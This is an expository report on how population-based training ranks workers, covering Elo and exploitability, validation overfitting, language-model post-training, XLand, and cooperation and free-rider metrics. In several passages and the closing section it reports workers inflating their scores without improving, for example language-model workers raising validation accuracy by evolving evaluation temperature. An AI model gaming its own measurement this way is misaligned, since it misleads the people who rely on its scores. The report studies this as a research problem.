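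The league had trained for about 14 times as many steps as the independent learners, so its higher rating may come partly from extra training. That doesn't weaken the comparison between the two measures, because in this game a large gain in rating came with almost no gain in resistance to a determined opponent.

Ranking workers directly by exploitability would address this, but the outer loop would need to train an opponent for each worker at every evaluation. Using a few exploiters for the whole population, as the league did, takes less compute but can reveal fewer weaknesses, since each exploiter needs to find only one way to win.

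### Ratings for members of a team

In team games, workers win or lose together with their partners. Where a team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings, as in Capture the Flag, each match changes both members' ratings by the same amount, because the result alone can't show which of them was responsible for it.

Suppose two workers on the same team both have ratings of 1000, but one has just improved and now plays at 1200. Against two opponents at 1000, the pair should win 76% of its matches, but the ratings imply 50%. With K = 32, each partner gains about 8 points per match on average, including the one that has not improved. Playing with many different partners corrects this error over time, as long as a team's strength is the sum of its members' strengths.

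Individual ratings don't add up to a team's strength when workers have different roles. Suppose that 25 of 30 workers are attackers and five are defenders, that a team of two attackers is as strong as a team of two defenders, and that a team with one of each is 200 points stronger than either. In random teams, a defender's partner is usually an attacker, so defenders win more often than attackers. Ratings fitted to these matches put defenders about 140 points above attackers.

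The formula then gives two defenders an 83% chance of beating two attackers, although the true chance is 50%. So a worker that compares two copies of itself with two copies of a defender, as in Capture the Flag, would probably copy the defender. With 15 of each, attackers and defenders would have equal ratings. Their ratings depend on how scarce their role is and on what their partners do.

Rating pairs of workers would capture how well they combine, but 30 workers form 465 possible pairs, including pairs of identical copies, and each pair needs enough matches for a reliable estimate. Deviation ratings can in principle handle a four-player game directly, but they need the expected result for every combination of workers, and 30 workers in four positions make 810,000 combinations before allowing for symmetry.

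## Does selecting on held-out tasks give a better measure of skill?

Held-out tasks measure skill better than training reward does when workers can memorise their training tasks or inflate their own reward. The advantage shrinks as the outer loop reuses the same held-out tasks, because selection begins to favour workers that happen to do well on those tasks. The advantage also depends on how well the tasks represent the skill the designer wants.

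### How selection fits the validation set

Experimenters can use held-out tasks to rank workers, as a validation set, or only to report results, as a test set. In Capture the Flag, the unfamiliar maps were test tasks because the ranking came from matches on other maps.

Ranking workers on a validation set gradually fits the population to that set, because a worker that copies another inherits whatever helped the donor on those tasks. Some of what it inherits would help on any similar task, but some helps only on the validation tasks. The donor may also have ranked high because it was lucky in one evaluation.

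*Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) describes this as overfitting at a higher level than the model's parameters. It adds that the effect may appear only after many evaluations, and that researchers have not agreed on a remedy.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often this happens in supervised learning, where models learn from labelled examples. They reanalysed published hyperparameter searches that had recorded both validation and test error. Each search keeps the setting with the best validation score so far, and overtuning occurs when an earlier choice had a lower test error than the present one. To compare searches, they express the loss as a share of the best improvement:

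relative overtuning = (test error now − lowest test error so far) / (test error at the start − lowest test error so far)

For example, a search that starts at 20% error, reaches 15% and ends with a setting at 16% has lost one of the five points it gained, a value of 0.2. A value of 1 means that selection lost the whole gain.

Schneider and colleagues left out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning barely improved test performance. About 60% of the remaining runs showed no overtuning, and about 10% ended up worse than where they started. The rates differed widely between collections of experiments, from almost none to more than half. Schneider and colleagues also cite a study that found little overfitting in Kaggle competitions, where entrants score many models on the same public test data. The tuning runs train a new model for each setting, whereas population-based training passes weights on,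 so overfitting to the validation tasks could build up over rounds.

One remedy in that literature is to redraw the split between training and validation data for each evaluation, which improved results on new data. In games with generated levels, the experimenter can similarly and easily create new validation levels for every round. All workers in a round would need to play the same levels, or differences in difficulty would affect the ranking.

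### Population-Based Post-Training

Xu and colleagues used all three sets of tasks to train language models after their basic training. All eight workers started from the same 4-billion-parameter model, and each had four GPUs for 66 hours. On Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles such as Sudoku and Minesweeper, a program checked each answer and gave a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not.

About every 24 minutes, a worker answered each of the 229 validation puzzles twice, and its score was the share of the 458 answers that were correct. It then compared that score with the others, at equal running time:

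- A worker outside the bottom quarter, which is two workers out of eight, carried on unchanged.
- A worker in the bottom quarter copied a stronger one if it trailed the best score by more than 5% of that score, or by more than the standard deviation of the population's scores if that was larger. With a best score of 78%, the smallest gap that triggers copying is 3.9 percentage points.
- If the gap was smaller but still above 2% of the best score (or a tenth of the standard deviation, if larger), the worker kept its weights and only its hyperparameters changed.

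The donor was chosen at random from the top three workers and up to ten earlier saved states that had scored at least as well as the current best. The baseline was eight independent runs with the same model and resources. Xu and colleagues also tested the method on Nemotron, which mixes mathematics, science questions, programming and instruction-following, and on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. The table below shows test accuracy averaged over the last fifth of training. The two right-hand columns give the test accuracy of the runs or workers that did best and worst on validation.

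| Tasks | Method | Average of all eight | Best on validation | Worst on validation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enigmata, well-tuned start | Independent | 75.40% | 78.00% | 73.03% |
| | Population | 77.59% | 78.12% | 77.03% |
| Enigmata, poor start | Independent | 40.87% | 45.86% | 26.70% |
| | Population | 76.40% | 76.74% | 75.79% |
| Nemotron | Independent | 49.28% | 56.81% | 44.48% |
| | Population | 60.57% | 62.03% | 60.85% |
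| AppWorld, normal test | Independent | 76.99% | 78.47% | 65.08% |
| | Population | 84.73% | 86.90% | 80.44% |
| AppWorld, challenge test | Independent | 56.83% | 68.35% | 42.09% |
| | Population | 63.18% | 64.24% | 67.15% |

The population had the higher average in every case, measured on tasks that were not used to decide which workers to copy. On Enigmata, the gain was 2.2 points from a well-tuned start and 35.5 points from a poor one, where the independent runs improved at first and then collapsed. The method matters less for choosing a single final model on well-tuned Enigmata, where the best independent run nearly matched the population's best worker. On the AppWorld challenge set, the independent run that led on validation beat the population's leader by four points.

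No population in the study used training reward to choose which workers to copy. AppWorld would have been a good place to compare training reward with validation score for this purpose, because it has only 90 training tasks, few enough to memorise. Its training reward also gives partial credit, so a worker that passes three of four checks earns 0.75, whereas validation counts a task only if every check passes.

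#### Did the validation order carry over to the test?

The independent runs did keep their validation order. The run ranked first on validation beat the last-ranked run by 5 points on well-tuned Enigmata, 19 points from the poor start and 26 points on the AppWorld challenge set. Validation scores could therefore separate good runs from bad ones when the difference was large.

Within the populations, the gaps were much smaller, usually about a point, because workers that copy one another end up alike. The order reversed on the AppWorld challenge set, where the worker ranked last on validation scored 67.15% and the validation leader scored 64.24%, though the same leader was ahead by more than six points on the normal test set. The challenge tasks are evidently harder, and a ranking on 55 validation tasks may not predict which workers do well on them.

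Another AppWorld experiment gives more reason for doubt. Five of eight runs started with altered hyperparameters, and then all eight trained without copying. The run with the highest validation score scored 72.77% on the normal test set, below the eight-run average of 75.61%.

These comparisons also make validation look more reliable than it is when workers are copied. The final ranking averages many evaluations over about 13 hours, whereas a copying decision uses only each worker's latest score. At 77% accuracy, chance variation in 458 answers gives a standard error of up to 2 points. If the standard error were 2 points, the highest and lowest scores among eight equally good workers would differ by about 5.7 points on average, which is more than the 3.9-point gap that triggers copying. AppWorld's validation set yields 110 attempts, so at 80% success the standard error is up to 3.8 points.

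Copying between equally good workers reduces variety for no gain. A lucky score can also have a lasting effect, because an earlier saved state can still be copied as long as its score matches or beats the current best.

#### Workers could change how the experiment measured them

A language model's temperature sets how random its choice of each next word is. Training always used a temperature of 1, but for validation and test the outer loop could vary it, between 0.05 and 0.75 on most benchmarks. A worker could therefore score higher on validation without any change to its weights. In the run from a poor start, the evaluation temperature began at 0.1 and the population's median ended at 0.057.

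Xu and colleagues repeated two experiments with the measurement settings fixed. For AppWorld, they also fixed the response length limit, which the outer loop could otherwise change.

| Tasks | Independent runs | Population, fixed settings | Population, changing settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron | 49.28% | 58.60% | 60.57% |
| AppWorld, normal test | 76.99% | 82.77% | 84.73% |
| AppWorld, challenge test | 56.83% | 60.33% | 63.18% |

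Most of the advantage remained on Nemotron and the normal AppWorld test, but only a little more than half remained on the challenge test. Part of the difference may be chance, since repeating the full Nemotron experiment with another random seed gave 59.76%, 0.8 points below the original. The 2.2-point gain on well-tuned Enigmata doesn't seem to depend on a change in temperature, because the version with copying and no mutation, in which the temperature couldn't change, scored 77.73%, slightly above the full method.

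Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. Someone who uses the model at its evolved temperature gets the full benefit. But the score is a sound measure of what the weights have learned only if every worker is tested under the same conditions.

#### Faults that held-out tasks share with training tasks

Held-out tasks can't expose an error in a checking program that training, validation and test all use. In the original Enigmata data, 3,070 of 6,024 sliding-tile boards had no solution because of mistakes in the generator. A model that always answered "no solution" would have earned about half the available score, and this habit would have raised all three scores. Xu and colleagues replaced the boards and repaired checkers in 13 puzzle families. They also dropped the crosswords, partly because 84.8% of the clue-answer pairs in the evaluation puzzles appeared word for word in training.

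For Gaia2, a test of personal-assistant agents, they split the tasks by simulated world. Each world has its own emails, contacts and files, and they put six worlds in training, two in validation and two in the test set. A worker couldn't score well on validation by remembering a user's data from training, though all the worlds have the same apps.

### Hyperparameters that fit the tuning seeds

In reinforcement learning, results depend not only on the tasks but also on the random seed, which determines a run's chance events, such as the network's initial weights and the starting position in each episode. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, chose hyperparameters on one set of seeds and then tested the best configuration on ten others. One of their methods was PB2, a version of population-based training that uses a statistical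 model to choose new hyperparameters. The table gives average costs (lower is better) on Pendulum, a simple balancing task.

| Tuning seeds | PB2, tuning | PB2, test | Random search, tuning | Random search, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 77.8 | 840.7 | 88.6 | 168.3 |
| 3 | 133.3 | 171.0 | 150.7 | 159.0 |
| 5 | 134.0 | 661.3 | 134.8 | 397.8 |
| 10 | 282.0 | 468.6 | 144.5 | 150.2 |

With one tuning seed, PB2 had the best score of any method on that seed and by far the worst on new ones. The gap nearly closed with three tuning seeds but widened again with five. The results vary so much between repetitions (661.3 has a standard deviation of 586.2) that the order of the rows means little. Eimer and colleagues suggest that averaging over more seeds makes the search harder, so it finds worse configurations. The problem also appeared on larger tasks and with methods that aren't population-based.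 On the video game Bigfish, PB2 did about five times worse on test seeds. On Acrobot, where a two-jointed arm has to swing itself upright, another tuning method called DEHB scored 70.6 on its tuning seed and 341.3 on new seeds (lower is better).

They recommend using separate seeds for tuning and testing, and reporting both. The advice applies most directly when someone wants to reuse the hyperparameters or claim that one algorithm beats another. Population-based training also produces a trained agent, and a lucky start is no drawback if that agent really plays well. Xu and colleagues found that much of the value lay in the trained weights. They combined the hyperparameters of their final Nemotron population into one fixed configuration and trained eight new models with it. These models did better than the original baseline but worse than the population.

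### Putting unlike tasks on one scale

An outer loop that uses many tasks has to combine their scores to rank agents. A plain average gives more weight to tasks with larger scores. *IMPALA* (2018) lists scores for a person and a trained agent on DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in DeepMind Lab. On a language task, the person scored 389.5 and the agent 593.1. In laser tag against one opponent on a large map, the person scored 12.7 and the agent 0.3. Averaged over these two tasks, the agent scores 296.7 and the person 201.1, although the agent can barely play laser tag.

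*IMPALA* instead measures each score s against the random player's r and the person's h, and takes the average over N tasks:

score = (1/N) Σ min[1, (s − r)/(h − r)]

By this measure the agent reaches 4% in laser tag. On the language task it would reach 152%, but the formula caps it at 100%, so its average over the two tasks is 52%. *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that the cap keeps a few tasks where an agent benefits from superhuman reaction times from dominating the total. But if the outer loop ranks workers by this score, a task stops affecting the ranking once every worker reaches human level on it, even if some are still improving.

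#### The choice of tasks sets the ranking

Even when scores are on a common scale, averaging them weights each skill by the number of tasks that test it. Suppose worker A scores 80 on mazes and 40 on laser tag, while worker B scores 60 and 70. With one task of each kind, B has the higher average, 65 to 60. With three similar mazes and one game of laser tag, A leads 70 to 62.5, and B would copy A.

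Nemotron's validation set weights task types unevenly. Of its 512 tasks, 160 are multiple-choice questions and 39 are programming problems. A worker that improves by 10 points on the multiple-choice questions gains 3.1 points overall, while the same improvement in programming adds only 0.8. The programming gain is smaller than the noise in a single evaluation, so it would rarely lead other workers to copy that worker.

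Balduzzi and colleagues extend Nash averaging to this problem by treating tasks as opponents, so adding a near-identical maze does not change the ranking. When they applied it to Atari games, human players tied with the best agents, which suggested to them that agents had not yet surpassed people overall. The method has two drawbacks for ranking workers by a particular skill. As *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* points out, it may base its ratings on only a few of the tasks, and it cannot give important tasks more weight.

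#### XLand's selection rule

DeepMind researchers tried another solution in XLand, a simulated 3D space with a vast number of possible games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a world, a goal for each player and a set of other players. An agent earns 1 point for each step in which its goal holds, for up to 900 steps. Agents can easily hold some goals for most of an episode but others for only a few steps, so raw scores aren't comparable across tasks.

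The researchers divided each score by an estimate of the best possible score, which they got from the strongest mixture of agents trained so far. They then took the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles of each worker's scaled scores. A 10th percentile of 0.2 means the worker reaches at least 20% of the estimated best score on nine tasks in ten.

Every 100 million steps, the outer loop looked for pairs in which one worker was at least as good as another at all three percentiles. The sum of its three scores also had to be more than 1% higher. The pair with the largest ratio of sums went through copying, unless the weaker worker had copied another in the previous 250 million steps. Here is an invented example:

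| Worker | 10th percentile | 20th percentile | 50th percentile | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 1.35 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.50 |

A and B would not copy each other, because B is better on hard tasks and A is better at the median. If the ranking used only the sum, A would copy B and the population would lose A's strength at the median. C is at least as good as both at every point, and its lead over A is the larger one (1.50/1.30 = 1.15), so A copies C.

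This rule penalises workers that fail on many tasks, a weakness that an average can hide. Ranking by the worst task would be stricter, but a few percent of the tasks were impossible, so every worker would have tied at zero. The percentiles don't show which tasks a worker fails, so a worker that forgets how to hide and learns how to climb can have the same three percentiles as before.

The validation set had 2,900 combinations of world and game. The test set had 1,678, each paired with seven groups of other players, which made 11,746 test tasks. The two sets shared no worlds or games. How the games are chosen affects the ranking as much as the formula does. The researchers chose them evenly across levels of competitiveness and balance between players, because random sampling could have left some kinds of game almost absent.

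Training ran through five generations, each learning partly from the previous generation's best agent. In the first two, the outer loop ranked workers by the share of tasks on which they scored at all, and the inner loop rewarded them for reaching a goal and then undoing it. The second generation scored on 91% of test tasks, but its 10th-percentile score was only 23%. From the third generation on, the outer loop ranked workers by score percentiles and the inner loop used the games' own rewards. The final agent scored on 95% of test tasks, including every task that was possible, and its 10th-percentile score was 82%.

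The metric and the training reward changed at the same time, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to either one. When Stooke and colleagues replaced population-based training with eight separate runs, the best agent's 10th percentile fell by about 20%. They did not compare the percentile rule with a simple average in the same population.

### What better measurement costs

Chance error falls with the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes four times as many trials. On Enigmata, one validation produces 458 answers, compared with a target of 320 per training iteration at the starting settings. Quadrupling the validation set would require 1,832 answers for each score. Xu and colleagues kept the validation sets small because validation ran on the same GPUs as training and slowed it down. Their Enigmata experiment used 2,112 GPU-hours per method, including evaluation.

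Scoring agents on games also takes many episodes. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) used 500 episodes on each of the 30 DMLab-30 levels to score its final agents because average returns vary so much. Ranking eight workers that thoroughly would take 120,000 episodes each time. In XLand's fifth generation, the validation tasks came with six possible other players. Playing one episode of each combination would take each worker about 16 million steps, or 16% of the 100 million steps between checks.

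Ranking workers less often frees compute for larger validation sets, which give each score more trials. It also gives the outer loop fewer chances to fit the validation tasks, and it makes population-based training less greedy, as it did in Doulazmi and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots. However, a worker whose training has collapsed wastes more compute before it can copy a better one.

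## What should be measured when the intended skill is cooperation?

The best way to measure cooperation is to pair workers with partners from outside the population, because workers that train together can develop conventions that work only with each other. When players' interests conflict, the score also has to reflect how well the whole group does, since a worker can raise its own return by leaving the work to others. Ranking workers by their results with one another does not detect either problem.

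### Private conventions

Many cooperative games can be played well in several ways, as long as the players agree on one. Two cooks in a ring-shaped kitchen can both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise, but they collide if they choose differently. A convention is an arbitrary choice of this kind. Zero-shot coordination means playing well with a partner one has never played with before.

Conventions can be far less obvious than a walking direction. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another limited hints. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of agents that hint "blue" to make a partner play the first card from the left. A partner from the same training run understands the signal, but an unfamiliar partner would take it as information about colour.

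To see how the outer loop treats conventions, suppose that six of ten workers walk clockwise and four walk anticlockwise. A pair that walks in the same direction delivers 10 soups, while a pair that walks in opposite directions delivers 2.

| Population | Average score with one another | Average score with a stranger who may go either way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 clockwise, 4 anticlockwise | 5.7 | 6 |
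| 10 clockwise | 10 | 6 |

In the first population, clockwise workers average 6.4 and anticlockwise workers 4.7, so the outer loop copies the clockwise ones. The population's score nearly doubles while its score with strangers stays the same. If one worker then learned to follow its partner's direction and delivered 9 soups with any partner, it would rank last among nine clockwise workers, which score 9.9. The outer loop would replace the only worker that cooperates well with strangers.

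Competitive games partly hide an agent's failure to anticipate how humans play. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with two small games in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the competitive game, an agent that prepares for a perfect opponent chooses a move that guarantees 3 points and earns 7 if a human opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, an agent that expects a perfect partner chooses a move that could earn 8 points but earns 1 if the human does something else. They suggest that the Capture the Flag agents may have done well alongside people more because of individual ability than coordination.

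### The Overcooked study

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, then plate the soup and deliver it for a shared reward of 20. They used five kitchens, including a cramped room, a ring, and one where neither cook could finish a soup alone.

For each kitchen, a population of three agents trained together in every pairing. The outer loop replaced the worst agent with a copy of the best, and each hyperparameter had a 33% chance of changing by 25%. The selection metric was therefore performance with the other members of the population. Another set of agents trained by self-play, with no selection.

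The researchers also recorded people playing together, about 16 games per kitchen, and split the recordings into two halves. They trained a network on each half to imitate the players, a technique called behaviour cloning. They used one network as a training partner for a further agent and the other, the "proxy human", only as a test partner.

The population and self-play agents earned high rewards with their own kind, but with the proxy human they struggled even to match the imitation agent. The agent trained with a human model did much better. In the ring kitchen, the population and self-play agents usually expected movement in one direction and kept colliding with a partner until the partner gave way.

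Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The agent trained with a human model scored higher than both other types in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Overall, its lead over both the population agents (p < 0.01) and the self-play agents (p = 0.01) was statistically significant. Before this analysis, the researchers removed 41 games, mostly ones in which the person watched the agent or got in its way instead of trying to cook. With those games included, the lead over the population agents remained significant, but the lead over the self-play agents was just short of significant (p = 0.06).

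The differences were smaller with real people than with the proxy, probably because people adapt. In the cramped room, the population agents kept to one delivery route even when a person blocked it, and people learned to stay out of the way. A score with human partners therefore depends partly on how people accommodate the agent.

The experiment changed the training partners but not the selection metric. It had no population that trained with its own members while the outer loop ranked them on results with a human model, so it can't show how much a better metric alone would have helped. The benefit would probably have been small, because the self-play agents failed in similar ways without any selection, which suggests that the inner loop is a source of conventions. With three workers, the outer loop may also have had no adaptable one to copy.

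### Scoring with unfamiliar partners

Cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs, is the easiest way to test whether a convention works with unfamiliar partners. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) describes it as an easy-to-run proxy for coordination with people. The gap between self-play and cross-play scores can be large. For three-player Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that agents trained with the Other-Play method averaged 23.98 with themselves, 17.36 with agents from other runs of the same method, and 12.18 with a bot that imitates human players. Even with a method designed to discourage private conventions, a high self-play score is therefore little evidence that agents will coordinate well with new partners.

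Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used scores with unfamiliar partners to decide which agents to test with people. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 self-play agents separately, so that each can settle on its own conventions, and saves each one at the start, midway and at the end of training. A new agent then trains with all 96 saved versions, which no longer learn, so it has to adapt to them. The early versions stand in for unskilled partners.

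Each agent then played with three kinds of partner it had not trained with: an imitation of human players, a varied set of self-play agents, and untrained agents that act at random. The table gives average deliveries per episode, across five kitchens, for the full method and a variant that trained only with the final versions of its partners.

| Test partner | All saved versions | Final versions only |
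| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The same order held with 114 human participants. Teams of a person and a Fictitious Co-Play agent made more deliveries than teams with a self-play agent, an agent trained with a human model, or an agent from a population of 32 that had trained together. Strouse and colleagues explain the last result by saying that a shared reward encourages agents in one population to play alike.

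Deliveries did not capture everything people cared about. Participants preferred the agent trained with a human model as a partner over an agent from the co-trained population (p = 0.003), although teams with the two agents did not differ significantly in deliveries. A metric based only on team score would rank the two agents about equally.

#### Preferences and worst cases

Measuring cooperation with people requires test partners that have their own preferences, because partners that all maximise the same score don't represent people who want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen that accepts onion soup and tomato soup, and a person who cooks only with tomatoes. A Fictitious Co-Play agent ignored the person's choice and added onions, which produced worthless mixed soups.

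An average across partners can also hide an agent's complete failure with one of them. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to describe different styles of play, such as a cook who only carries onions to the pot, and to write a program for each style. The researchers then tested an agent trained with these programs alongside scripted partners that they had specified without a language model. In Overcooked, the agent's average reward with its worst partner was 31.2, compared with 11.2 for the best of the four older methods. Self-play and Fictitious Co-Play both scored zero.

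The Fictitious Co-Play agent scored zero because it never put an onion in a pot with any of the four test partners. If its partner didn't either, the team made no soup. The new method's result is less secure than its average suggests. The standard deviation over five runs was 44.6, so some runs probably also scored close to zero with their worst partner.

These methods train one agent against a fixed set of partners, and no worker copies another, although some papers call this population-based training. An outer loop could still use the same test by splitting the partners into a validation set and a test set, as with puzzles.

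### Do larger and more varied populations help?

Some populations produce agents that cooperate better with agents they did not train with, but the benefit depends on the game. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 1, 2, 4 and 8 agents on a single level in each of four grid games, and also populations of 16 in Capture the Flag. They then grouped agents from different populations on a level that both populations had trained on, which tested the agents with new co-players without changing the map.

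They measured variety by expected action variation, roughly the probability that two randomly chosen members of a population would act differently in the same situation. It rose with population size in all four games, but performance with new co-players improved in only two:

- In HarvestPatch, where six players share apples that grow back more slowly when few are left, population size made no detectable difference.
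- In Traffic Navigation, where eight players try to reach their destinations without colliding, it also made no detectable difference.
- In Overcooked, agents from larger populations earned more, with most of the gain coming from the step from one agent to two.
- In Capture the Flag, Elo ratings rose from 751 for one agent to 936 for two, 1042 for four, 1123 for eight and 1145 for sixteen.

Elo ratings imply that the Capture the Flag agents from populations of two would beat those trained alone 74% of the time, while agents from populations of sixteen would beat those from populations of eight only 53% of the time.

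Training on varied levels had a more consistent effect. In all four games, the gap between scores on training levels and new levels was close to zero once agents had trained on about 1,000 levels. In Overcooked, a pair did best on new levels when both partners had trained on many levels. An agent's score in a mixed pair therefore depends on its partner's training as well as its own. The outer loop can compare workers only if they are tested with the same partners.

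Agents trained on varied levels still need to train with varied partners. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested both kinds of variety in a game where two agents earn reward by standing on the same one of two goals. Every method worked with familiar partners and familiar goal positions. Self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents trained on fixed positions failed when the goals moved. Self-play agents trained on many positions handled new ones but did worse with new partners. When both the positions and the partner were new, they scored about half as much as an agent trained with varied partners on varied positions.

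Zhang and colleagues then tested the combined method in Overcooked with 73 people on two kitchens that its agent had never trained on. The agent outscored five other methods, including four that had trained on those kitchens, and participants rated it the most adaptable. It had also learned to predict the next state of the game, which requires anticipating the partner's moves, and it performed worse with other agents when the researchers removed this prediction step.

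#### Variety is not the skill either

Selecting a training population for variety does not guarantee that agents will learn to cooperate. *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) tested a search for partners that behave as differently as possible. The search produced the most varied population in the paper's Overcooked comparison, but agents trained with that population did worse with new partners. Several measures of diversity did not predict performance.

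Results from Zhang and colleagues fit this finding. Their agent did better than that of a rival method, CoMeDi, although its partners scored 0.30 for how differently they acted in the same situations and CoMeDi's scored 0.43. Their agent had also trained on varied kitchens and learned to predict states, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of partner variety. Teiletche and colleagues suggest that one reason such measures fail is that two cooks can take different paths through a kitchen while following the same plan.

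Researchers also disagree about whether Overcooked measures conventions at all. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) attribute most failures with new partners in the original game to poor state coverage, meaning that a new partner leads the agent into situations it never met in training. They consider the game unsuitable for testing coordination with new partners and offer a version with hidden information and chance events, in which seeing every situation during training is not enough to coordinate well.

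Carroll and colleagues had considered a similar explanation and thought it unlikely, partly because an agent that planned afresh in every situation also did badly with the proxy human. Both explanations could be partly right, and under either one a low score with strangers is a fault. They call for different remedies, because wider experience of the game would fix poor coverage but would not teach an agent to recognise a partner's convention.

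### Free riders and contributors

In Overcooked, the partners share every reward, so neither can gain at the other's expense. In HarvestPatch, a player that strips the trees benefits at once, but the whole group loses later apples. McKee and colleagues found the highest individual rewards in HarvestPatch among agents that had trained on one level and joined five players that had trained on 10,000. Agents that had trained on 10,000 levels and joined five players that had trained on one earned the lowest. This would be expected if some agents exploited the restraint of others, although the rewards alone don't establish that. In such a game, a worker's own return depends partly on how its co-players behave.

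A public-goods game shows the difficulty in numbers. Each of four players has 10 units and contributes all or none of them. The game doubles the contributions and splits the total equally among the four, whether or not they contributed. Each contributed unit therefore returns 2 units to the group but only half a unit to the player who gave it. With k contributors, each player receives 5k units from the pool, and a player who contributed nothing also keeps its 10.

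| Group | Each contributor ends with | Each free rider ends with | Group total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 contributors, 1 free rider | 15 | 25 | 70 |
| 1 contributor, 3 free riders | 5 | 15 | 50 |
| 4 contributors | 20 | – | 80 |
| 4 free riders | – | 10 | 40 |

Among the eight workers in the first two groups, free riders earn the most in each group and average 17.5, compared with 12.5 for contributors. An outer loop that ranks individuals by payoff would replace contributors with free riders until nobody contributed and everyone earned 10, half of what they would earn if everyone contributed.

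Ranking by group total puts the group with three contributors ahead. But if the outer loop scores each worker by its group's total, the free rider in that group also gets 70, while the lone contributor in the other group gets 50. A single game could lead the lone contributor to copy the free rider. In a large population with random groups, a contributor's group totals 10 more on average than a free rider's. If half the population contributes, chance differences in the three partners give the total a standard deviation of 8.7, so a reliable ranking needs many games. Ratings for members of a team have the same problem of shared credit.

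Changing who plays with whom can reverse the ranking of individuals even when the metric stays the same. If the same eight workers form the last two groups in the table, each contributor ends with 20 and each free rider with 10.

### The altruism study

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, tried these arrangements with a population of 50 agents, five of which played in each episode. In Cleanup, players get a reward of 1 for each apple, but apples stop growing unless somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Players can also tag one another, which lowers the tagger's reward by 1 and the victim's by 50.

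The selection metric was a running average of an agent's return from the game itself, apples minus tagging penalties. Each new episode had a weight of 0.001, so the average reflected roughly the last thousand episodes. During training, agents could also receive an internal reward from a small "reward network" that took the recent rewards of all five players as input. The network's weights could evolve to reward an agent for others' success or penalize it for unequal results. The metric excluded this internal reward.

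The researchers compared two ways of evolving these networks. With individual reward networks, each agent had its own network, and the outer loop selected the two together on the agent's own return. With shared reward networks, policies and reward networks formed separate populations, and each episode combined five different policies with one reward network that all five used. The outer loop still ranked policies on individual return, but it ranked reward networks on the total return of the five players.

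They also compared random matchmaking with assortative matchmaking, which groups agents of similar cooperativeness. For Cleanup, they ranked agents by how many steps each agent spent cleaning in the last episode. For Harvest, they ranked agents by how far each agent's return fell below the group's average.

| Reward network | Matchmaking | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Random | Group return near 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
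| None | Assortative | No better |
| Individual | Random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Individual | Assortative | Very high in both |
| Shared, ranked on group return | Random | As high as individual networks with assortative matchmaking |

The return of 400 in Harvest is what a group gets when everyone picks apples as fast as possible. Individual networks failed to prevent this under random matchmaking because, as in the public-goods example, a network that made its owner generous lowered the owner's rank. When similar agents were grouped together, cooperators benefited from one another's work.

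Assortative matchmaking had no effect without reward networks. It also needs an honest measure of how cooperative each agent is, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge isn't normally available. Their shared reward networks don't need this measure, but they assume that every agent knows the others' rewards exactly.

The shared design also solves the credit problem from the public-goods game. All five players use the same reward network, so a network can't score well by making one player exploit partners that use a better network. The group's total reflects the network's effect on all of them, and constant reshuffling of policies averages out the differences between players.

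The comparison changed two things at once, because the networks were both shared by the group and selected on group return. No version gave each agent its own network and ranked that network on group return. The public-goods example suggests that this would work with enough games, but more slowly. Since the outer loop kept ranking policies on individual return, the experiment does show that selection on individual return need not destroy cooperation if another part of the agent is selected on group return.

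All these returns came from games within one population. They show that its members could sustain cooperation with one another, but their cooperation could still depend on a convention specific to that population about who cleans and when. Testing for that would require placing some of them in games with agents from a separate run, as McKee and colleagues did in their version of the harvesting game.

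## When does a selection metric become a gameable proxy for the skill?

A selection metric becomes gameable when a worker can raise it without getting better at the task. Four conditions make this possible:

- Workers inherit traits that alter the measurement.
- The yardstick is the population, which selection keeps changing.
- The metric covers fewer situations than the skill.
- The metric rewards early gains over final ability.

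The evidence is strongest for metrics that reward early gains, because researchers have reduced that fault, rerun the populations and obtained much better agents. Evidence for the other conditions comes mainly from tests on finished agents.

### Inherited traits that alter the measurement

Workers pass on their settings along with their network weights, and some settings affect the score. A worker ranked on its own return can rise in the ranking by increasing its reward weights, and a language model can rise by changing the temperature it uses to answer validation questions.

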